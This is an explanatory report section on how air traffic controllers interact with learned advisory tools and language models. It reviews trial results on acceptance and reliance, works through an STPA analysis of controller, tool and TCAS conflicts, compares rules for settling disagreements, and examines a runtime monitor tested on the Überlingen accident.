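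| Sweden, 134° | Usually accepted personal and group proposals, and often nudged or changed the optimised ones | No significant difference |

In the Italian 68° conflict, controllers preferred the optimised model's proposals, which took no account of their habits. The likely reason is the distance between the aircraft. In Italy, the model's target distance was six to eight nautical miles, and its proposal came early. In Sweden, the target was more than ten, about twice the usual minimum of five, and the proposal came later than those of most personal models. In the Swedish 68° conflict, controllers changed the optimised model's planned distance by an average of two nautical miles, and the personal models' by 0.7.

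Often the controller's plan and the advisory called for the same action and differed only in how much room to leave between the aircraft. Neither margin is a mistake if the aircraft stay legally separated.

Explanations did not raise acceptance of the advisories overall, and in some conditions acceptance fell as controllers saw more information. Controllers who knew the target distance could more easily notice that they would have chosen a different one. With more information, controllers whose usual margin was close to the model's tended to respond as well or better, while the others generally responded worse. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from these results that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing".

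That conclusion needs care, because a controller can't know in advance that the system is right. MAHALO tested nine combinations of model and explanation, but none included deliberately wrong advice, so the explanations had no planted errors to reveal. Explanations may be useful mainly when the advice is wrong. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explanations where the system and the controller differ, and they accept that an explanation may properly lead a controller to reject the advice.

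### Newer agents and language models

More recent work focuses less on whether a machine imitates a particular controller and more on whether it controls traffic competently. In Project Bluebird, which the British air traffic service NATS runs with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, instructors grade software agents much as they grade trainees. Carvell and colleagues describe an assessment with three half-hour simulations. The instructor reports on safety, planning and other skills, and a certified assessor then judges the reports as a whole.

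Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of the project's agents. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for the best combination of flight paths. Neither is a learned system, but both pose a similar problem for controllers because they produce instructions the controller did not choose.

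The controllers judged the agents by professional standards. They complained that Hawk treated a slow aircraft as a concern when the one behind was gaining on it at only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". They also could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. Falcon displayed complete plans, but the controllers found it harder to follow because there was so much to take in. They became steadily more negative about an agent when it repeatedly failed to act early. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust a safe and transparent agent if it does not control traffic the way they think it should.

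These are preliminary findings from observation. The controllers did not have to accept or reject anything, so there are no acceptance rates or response times to compare with MUFASA's.

Language models raise a different concern, because they can use the right phrases for a wrong instruction. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with a human controller. The best configuration scored 0.31 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording. Adding a sample transcript made most models sound more like a controller but did not improve their decision scores. The study recommends keeping current models out of the control loop.

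In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), models often identified the type of instruction correctly but got critical details wrong, such as the runway. These results could change with better models. The study did not test whether controllers would catch such errors, leaving that to future trials with people. Correct phrasing might make the errors harder to notice, especially for a busy controller who has heard many correct messages.

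### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Over-reliance, which researchers often call automation bias, means accepting wrong advice or overlooking a problem because the system has not reported it. The two errors have different consequences, and measures that reduce one can increase the other.

**When controllers reject correct advice,** they lose time and have to solve the conflict themselves. All 175 rejections in MUFASA were of correct advice, by the researchers' design. Controllers took 6.9 seconds on average to reject an advisory and 4.7 to accept one. The loss is modest if the controller's own solution is sound and there is time to carry it out, but serious if the tool has detected something the controller missed, such as a third aircraft on the new path.

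When controllers accept wrong advice, they may leave a conflict unsolved or create a new one. They may also stop watching the conflict because they think they have dealt with it. Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO can show how often this would happen, but there is some indirect evidence from other groups of people.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested how airline pilots choose another airport when they have to divert. In one scenario, the system recommended Hanover without accounting for heavy traffic there. Four groups of eight pilots each used a different version of the system, one of which had no AI. Between one and six pilots in each group chose Hanover. The groups are too small to give a reliable rate, but a controller's tool could also lack a decisive fact.

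In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US military academy made an identification and then received advice from an AI system, which sometimes contradicted them. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the system fails to report, which is another form of over-reliance.

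*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automation, in aviation for example, have both missed problems that it didn't report and acted on its incorrect advice. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

Professional controllers may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their real work. Online workers paid by the task had less reason to check. But the pilots who chose Hanover were also experts. A controller with a dozen aircraft on the screen may also want to check a proposal but lack the time.

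### Why a high acceptance rate is not enough

An acceptance rate combines good decisions with bad ones. Suppose a tool makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. These invented figures compare three controllers:

| Controller | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Recognises every error | 90 | 0 | 90% |
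| Accepts nine in ten of both kinds | 81 | 9 | 90% |

The last two controllers have the same acceptance rate, although one makes no errors and the other makes 18. The controller with the highest rate accepts every wrong proposal. To tell them apart, a trial has to include wrong advice and count the responses to it separately. It also needs to include enough wrong advice, because a controller who catches all five errors in a trial could still miss nearly half of such errors in the long run.

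The rate is also a poor measure of trust. The Swedish controllers who accepted proposals they disagreed with may have thought the difference too small to argue about. Westin and colleagues mention another possibility from an experiment in which some students agreed with a diagnostic aid in most trials, even though it was wrong in a fifth of them. The students may have been trying to find out how reliable the aid was. Testing an aid this way in a simulator puts no passengers at risk.

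Developers could try to raise acceptance by matching the advice to each controller's habits, but this would also reproduce bad habits. It could remove a useful disagreement when the controller had overlooked something. Westin raises the related ethical problem that controllers can come to trust a system because it matches their style, regardless of how well it performs.

### How the trials differ from the Überlingen conflict

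The controllers in MUFASA had less time to answer than the Tupolev's crew had between the TCAS command and the collision, but their position was much easier. They could reject a proposal and still have time to try something else. MUFASA's simulator ran at four times normal speed, so the 15 seconds allowed for an answer corresponded to a minute of flight. MAHALO ran at twice normal speed and paused after each answer while the controller filled in ratings. Neither experiment required controllers to abandon a manoeuvre they had already begun, as the Tupolev's crew would have had to do to follow the TCAS command.

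The controllers also received advice from only one system, and nobody else was acting on that advice. In both projects they sent instructions by data link instead of by voice, and no pilot received a contrary command from another system. A controller who rejected a proposal therefore overrode only the software, whereas the Tupolev's crew, by going against their advisory, also cancelled the effect of the Boeing's manoeuvre.

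Researchers could now build a closer test. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which pilots and controllers can both take part and an assistant can warn either of them. In preliminary runs with runway conflicts, the assistant gave its first warning after about 7.7 seconds on average, and speech recognition alone took about 5.9 seconds. With the same delay at Überlingen, an assistant would have warned the controller of the TCAS command just after he began repeating his order to descend.

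## How should a controller and a learned advisory be coordinated when they disagree?

The trials with controllers did not include TCAS, so they can't show what happens when a controller, a learned tool and TCAS all respond to the same conflict. Analysts can use STPA to explore this case without a trial. The example below uses invented aircraft and assumed numbers, and does not analyze a real tool.

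Aircraft A and B are level at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks that will bring them together, closing at 720 knots, or 12 nautical miles a minute. The controller must keep them 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally. He plans to descend A to 35,000 feet, but a learned tool on his screen advises climbing it to 37,000 feet. Either manoeuvre would work if nothing else changed. Both aircraft carry TCAS, which may issue resolution advisories (RAs) in the last 35 seconds.

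The controller must begin his instruction at least 85 seconds before the aircraft meet. They will be five miles apart 25 seconds before they meet, and by then A must have changed altitude by 1,000 feet, which takes 40 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute. The remaining 20 seconds are an assumed allowance for the instruction, the crew's reply and the start of the manoeuvre. A later instruction may still prevent a collision, but the crew could still be carrying it out when TCAS issues its commands.

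### The control structure and its unsafe actions

The loss to prevent is a mid-air collision. The analysis covers three hazards: aircraft A and B lose separation, one of them moves into the path of a third aircraft, or a crew receives an instruction that contradicts an active resolution advisory.

In the control structure, the controller instructs both crews by radio and gets feedback from their replies and his radar display. The advisory tool sends advice only to the controller. It receives surveillance data, flight plans and the instructions he enters in the computer, but not what he says on the radio. Each aircraft's TCAS commands its own crew and coordinates directly with the other aircraft's TCAS, but has no connection to the controller or the tool.

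The controller can reject the tool's advice, so it isn't strictly a command. The analysis still treats it as a control action, because bad advice creates a hazard if the controller accepts it, and missing advice creates one if the controller has come to rely on the tool.

| How the action is unsafe | Controller's instruction | Tool's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | He instructs neither crew while the aircraft converge | The tool gives no advice about a conflict he hasn't noticed |
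| Given when it creates a hazard | He descends A towards a third aircraft at 35,000 feet | The tool advises a climb that A is too heavy to make in time |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | He tells A to descend less than 85 seconds before the aircraft meet | The advice changes to "climb" after he has begun telling A to descend |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | He leaves the order to descend in force after TCAS has commanded A to climb | The screen still shows "climb A" when A is already well into its descent |

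Changed advice can be unsafe even if it is better than the advice it replaces, because the controller may no longer be able to act on it.

### From scenarios to constraints

The next step is to ask how these actions could come about. The Überlingen accident suggests four mechanisms.

The controller's display may show older data than the tool uses. Suppose the display updates every 12 seconds, as in Zurich, while the tool receives new positions every second. B's crew begin an unplanned descent just after the display has updated. The tool detects this and advises the controller to climb A, but he still sees B at 36,000 feet, so descending A looks just as good to him and he rejects the advice. At 1,500 feet per minute, B will have lost 300 feet before the display shows any change.

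If the controller has told B to descend, the tool's calculations may also depend on B's crew complying and providing half of the separation. With both aircraft moving at 1,500 feet per minute, gaining 1,000 feet of separation takes 20 seconds instead of 40, so a later climb by A appears safe. If B's crew don't respond, the aircraft will be only 500 feet apart when they reach the horizontal minimum. Similarly, the stronger command to the Boeing over Überlingen would have helped only if the Tupolev had climbed.

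A controller can unknowingly contradict the tool if its advice changes while he is speaking. Suppose the advice at first matches his own plan, and he begins telling A to descend. Before he finishes, a third aircraft appears in the tool's data at 35,000 feet and the advice changes to "climb". He completes the instruction without looking back at the screen, believing that he has followed the tool.

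In the remaining scenario, the controller thinks too early that he has solved the conflict. A's crew acknowledge the descent, and the radar shows the aircraft leaving 36,000 feet. The tool predicts enough separation and removes the conflict from the screen, so the controller turns to other traffic. Then B starts to descend as well, perhaps because its crew misheard a call meant for A. The Zurich controller made the same mistake without a tool, but in this scenario the cleared screen appears to confirm the controller's belief.

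Each scenario leads to a constraint that engineers could test. The time and height limits are placeholders.

| Scenario | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Old display | The heights on the display must be no more than two seconds older than the data behind the advice | Delay the radar feed in a simulator and compare the time stamps |
| Assumed compliance | Advice for one aircraft must maintain separation even if the other stays level | Rerun every proposal with the other crew not responding |
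| Changed advice | An alert must sound within one second if new advice contradicts an instruction the controller is giving or has given | Change the best solution at every second from just before a transmission until just after it |
| Conflict closed too early | The conflict must stay on the screen until the aircraft are actually separated, with an alert within five seconds if either leaves its expected height | Make the other aircraft descend after the crew's reply, while the controller is at another workstation |

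The constraint on changed advice exposes a gap in the control structure. The tool doesn't receive the controller's words, so it can't detect when its advice contradicts them. Speech recognition could supply the words, but in the AIRHILT simulator it was far too slow for a one-second limit. A signal from the controller's transmit button would arrive immediately, but it would show only that he was speaking.

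The constraints also conflict with each other. Fresher data will make the tool change its advice more often, so it is more likely to contradict an instruction that the controller has just given. The designers of TCAS faced a similar choice when they made reversals hard to trigger. The constraint on compliance also doesn't cover every case. If aircraft B climbs as fast as aircraft A, A's climb will never separate them, so the system still needs a last defence that reacts to what both aircraft actually do.

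### What changes with several controlling components

The table of unsafe actions includes a conflict with TCAS because one occurred in the accident. An ordinary STPA table covers one controlling component at a time, so it can easily miss such a conflict. Two MIT theses that Leveson supervised extend STPA to address this.

One approach lists combinations of commands. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, take two controlling components that can each give or withhold two commands. That makes four yes-or-no choices and 16 combinations (2⁴), and the analyst asks when each of them would lead to a hazard. In the example, the controller and TCAS can each tell A's crew to climb or descend. Nine combinations remain after removing those in which one of them commands both directions at once. Four of the nine are:

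| Controller | TCAS | When the combination is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No command | No command | A and B are converging at the same height |
| Descend | No command | B is also descending |
| Descend | Climb | B's crew are following a TCAS command to descend |
| Climb | Climb | B is also climbing, against its own RA |

The Tupolev's crew faced the combination of "descend" and "climb". An analyst could have entered this combination in an ordinary table as the context of the controller's instruction, but only after thinking of it. A complete list of combinations includes it automatically.

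Kopeikin and colleagues also list eight ways to order two components' commands, such as one starting before the other starts or ends. Over Überlingen the controller spoke first, while in the Swiss incident of 2011 TCAS commanded the Raytheon's crew before the controller contradicted it. An RA can also end while the controller's earlier instruction is still in force. The crew should then return to their clearance, but that may be a descent the controller chose before either aircraft had maneuvered.

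These lists grow quickly. If the controller, the tool and TCAS could each tell both aircraft to climb or descend, there would be 4,096 combinations (2¹²). Kopeikin (2024) therefore developed an algorithm that groups similar cases and automates part of the work. His full method, STPA-Teaming, looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the example, there would be a gap if the controller expected the tool to handle the conflict but the tool was only set up to advise. Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and reports that it found causal factors an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case and from the method's own developer.

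The other approach is to identify what good coordination requires. Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) added steps to both STPA and CAST. (He is not the Chris Johnson who reviewed the BFU's report.) His STPA-Coordination guides analysts through four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) lists authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding among these elements.

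*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) stresses that coordination differs from communication. RA downlink, for example, would show the controller the TCAS command but would not by itself stop him from contradicting it.

Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to a Norwegian course for drone operators, who handled up to three drones each. When the operators swapped roles, they sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or came from a peer. A learned advisory could cause the same confusion if "climb A" sometimes meant "this would work" and sometimes "do this now". Operators handling several drones also received so many automatic alerts that they missed some cues or responded late.

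Kip Johnson compared his method with an official hazard analysis of bringing drones into military and civil airspace, and with the official reports on a Patriot missile's friendly-fire accident in 2003. He found additional hazards and recommendations in both cases. As with Kopeikin's comparison, this evidence comes from the method's developer. The work also takes time. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours building a computer model of one analysis, which covered a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft. A control centre with many sectors would need much more time.

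Listing combinations is better for finding a conflict, while the elements of coordination suggest what might be missing when one occurs. The two approaches complement each other, but neither determines whether the controller or the advisory should prevail.

### Five rules for a disagreement

No published study seems to compare the possible rules directly. The simulation by Rungta and colleagues comes closest to what such a study would need, because users can give a simulated person an initial belief, such as "TCAS should overrule the controller", and so could run the same conflict under different rules. Until researchers do this, the worked example can at least show when each rule is likely to succeed or fail.

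**The human prevails.** This rule works best when there are minutes to spare and the controller has information missing from the tool's data. Suppose A's crew have just told him that they can climb at only 300 feet per minute. The climb to 37,000 feet would take more than three minutes, so he is right to reject the tool's advice and descend A. The rule fails when he rejects correct advice because his display hasn't yet shown B's descent, or when he isn't looking at the conflict. Making him answer every warning would reduce the danger of inattention, but it wouldn't correct an outdated display.

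**The machine prevails.** This rule works best when the controller can't attend to the conflict. In Zurich, a tool with the authority to act could have separated the aircraft while the controller was busy with the A320. The rule can fail when an aircraft is too heavy to climb as fast as the tool expects. Suppose the tool orders a climb that should produce 1,000 feet of separation in 40 seconds, but the aircraft gains only 200 feet. The controller could have prevented this, but the rule requires him to let the order stand.

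**Authority passes at a set time.** The controller might decide until 85 seconds before the aircraft meet, and the tool after that, until TCAS takes over. Everyone would know in advance who was in charge. But the controller's authority could end while he was still giving an instruction. If he starts telling A to descend at 88 seconds and needs eight seconds to say it, the tool may have ordered a climb before he finishes. The risk is greater if he is working from a 12-second-old picture, because he may think he has more time than he does. A safer version would transfer his unfinished instruction along with the authority, so that the tool had to start from the descent already under way.

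One approach is to send all advice from the ground through the controller, so that he and the tool can disagree without the crew hearing two answers. This is the simplest protection against a repeat of the conflict with a learned tool, and it has little downside when there is time to talk. But if the controller is at another workstation or the frequency is busy, the tool's warning won't reach the crew either. The rule also can't include TCAS, because a last defence that depended on the controller's radio would fail along with it. With TCAS exempt, the crew could still get contradictory instructions from TCAS and the controller when there is least time to resolve them.

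**Both must agree before anything is sent.** Two checks can catch more errors than one, so this rule could suit a change that can wait, such as a shorter route. But if the controller wants to descend aircraft A in a conflict and the tool advises a climb, neither crew receives an instruction, although either manoeuvre would have worked. Such deadlocks could be common, since controllers in the MUFASA trial sometimes rejected even their own earlier solutions. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety, because a wrong altitude from a transponder would mislead both the controller and the tool. Leveson warns more generally that redundancy can increase the risk of accidents caused by interactions between components.

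The rules fail at different times, so there is good reason to combine them. While there are minutes left, the controller could choose the manoeuvre, provided that he answers every conflict warning and that all instructions from the ground go through him. He should send an instruction by the 85-second deadline even if the tool still disagrees, because by then waiting is more dangerous than choosing the worse of two workable solutions. If TCAS issues an RA, the RA alone should determine height, and the controller's display should show it so that he knows to stop giving instructions.

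This arrangement still can't withdraw an instruction that the controller gave just before the RA. Only the crew can resolve a conflict between the two, so they need to know that the RA overrides any altitude instruction, including one they have already begun to follow.

### Checking the rules in real time

A program can check whether people are following such rules while there is still time to correct mistakes. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares spoken instructions with ICAO procedures, and tried it on a reconstruction of the Überlingen accident.

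The monitor needs three kinds of input: the radio conversation, surveillance data on how the aircraft are moving, and observations from on board, such as an active RA. Speech recognition turns the radio calls into text. A language model then extracts who said what to which aircraft, for example that the controller told a certain flight to descend to 12,000 feet. The program combines these facts with the aircraft data in a single record with time stamps, and checks the record against rules written as formulas. One common form is:

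G(p → F≤d q)

G means "at every point in the record", and F≤d means "at some point within the next d seconds", so the formula requires that whenever p happens, q follows within d seconds. For example, if p is a TCAS command to climb, q is the aircraft climbing and d is five seconds, the formula expresses ICAO's rule for responding to an RA. The monitor treats the rule as undecided until the five seconds are up. If the aircraft still isn't climbing by then, the monitor reports a violation and the facts behind it. The five-second limit comes from ICAO, but Luvini and colleagues had to choose the other deadlines themselves, such as 30 seconds for a crew to read back an instruction.

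For Überlingen, the monitor detected these violations:

| Rule | What the monitor detected | Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the RA within five seconds | The Tupolev was not climbing | 21:35:01 | 31 |
| Don't manoeuvre against the RA | The Tupolev was descending | 21:35:01 | 31 |
| Don't give a contrary instruction during an RA | The controller told the crew to descend again | 21:35:03 | 29 |

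It also flagged that the Tupolev's crew never reported their RA to the controller. In a reconstruction of the 2006 Comair accident at Lexington, Kentucky, it detected the take-off from the wrong runway 19 seconds before impact.

The times for Überlingen look better than a controller in Zurich could have expected, because Luvini and colleagues took the TCAS commands from the BFU's report. A live monitor would have to receive them from the aircraft or, without a downlink for resolution advisories (RAs), infer them from the radio or the flight paths. In Zurich, neither showed any sign of an RA until after the controller had repeated his order.

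The alert at 21:35:03 would also have come too late to stop the controller from speaking. Its timestamp marks when the event happened, not when the monitor finished processing it. A live version would have to receive enough of the instruction to interpret, then extract its meaning, which typically took 0.3 to 1.6 seconds depending on the language model. The alert at 21:35:01 would have been more useful because it didn't depend on speech and came two seconds before the controller repeated his order.

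Luvini and colleagues judged the accident by ICAO texts from 2012 and 2016, not by the unclear rules of 2002. Their rule for controllers is also stricter than ICAO's traditional one. It applies as soon as an RA is active, whether or not the controller knows about it, while ICAO's applies once a crew have reported the RA. The stricter rule is sensible for a warning system, but it would be unfair to use it to assign blame.

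Other formulas could produce unhelpful alerts if programmers applied them literally. One prohibits a controller from repeating an instruction before the crew have acknowledged it, although repeating an unanswered urgent call is usually right. The rule against descending during a "climb" command would also trigger an alert for a crew who were already descending for an ordinary reason when it was issued and responded as quickly as possible.

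On real traffic, the results depended heavily on the language model. The test covered three busy hours at an airport near Pittsburgh, in which people had identified 12 violations, mostly in how crews repeated instructions back. The monitor's scores imply that, with the most accurate model, it found 11 of the 12 and raised about three false alarms. With the faster model that Luvini and colleagues suggest for live use, it found eight and raised about six false alarms. The monitor also gave the expected answer in all 1,495 artificial situations, but these tested the logic of the formulas without requiring it to understand speech. None of these situations covered the formulas about RAs, which were tested only on the Überlingen reconstruction.

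The same approach could enforce some of the constraints from the worked example. The constraint "Sound an alert within one second if the advice contradicts the instruction" has the form shown above, and another of the monitor's patterns could keep a conflict on the screen until the aircraft are separated. The monitor would also need the tool's advice as an input, and it would have to process the instruction faster than it does now.

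Luvini and colleagues accept that controllers must try the system before it enters operation, particularly to see how they cope with false alarms. In the Pittsburgh test, more than two in five of the faster model's alarms were false. A controller used to that many false alarms might well finish repeating an instruction before checking a new alarm.
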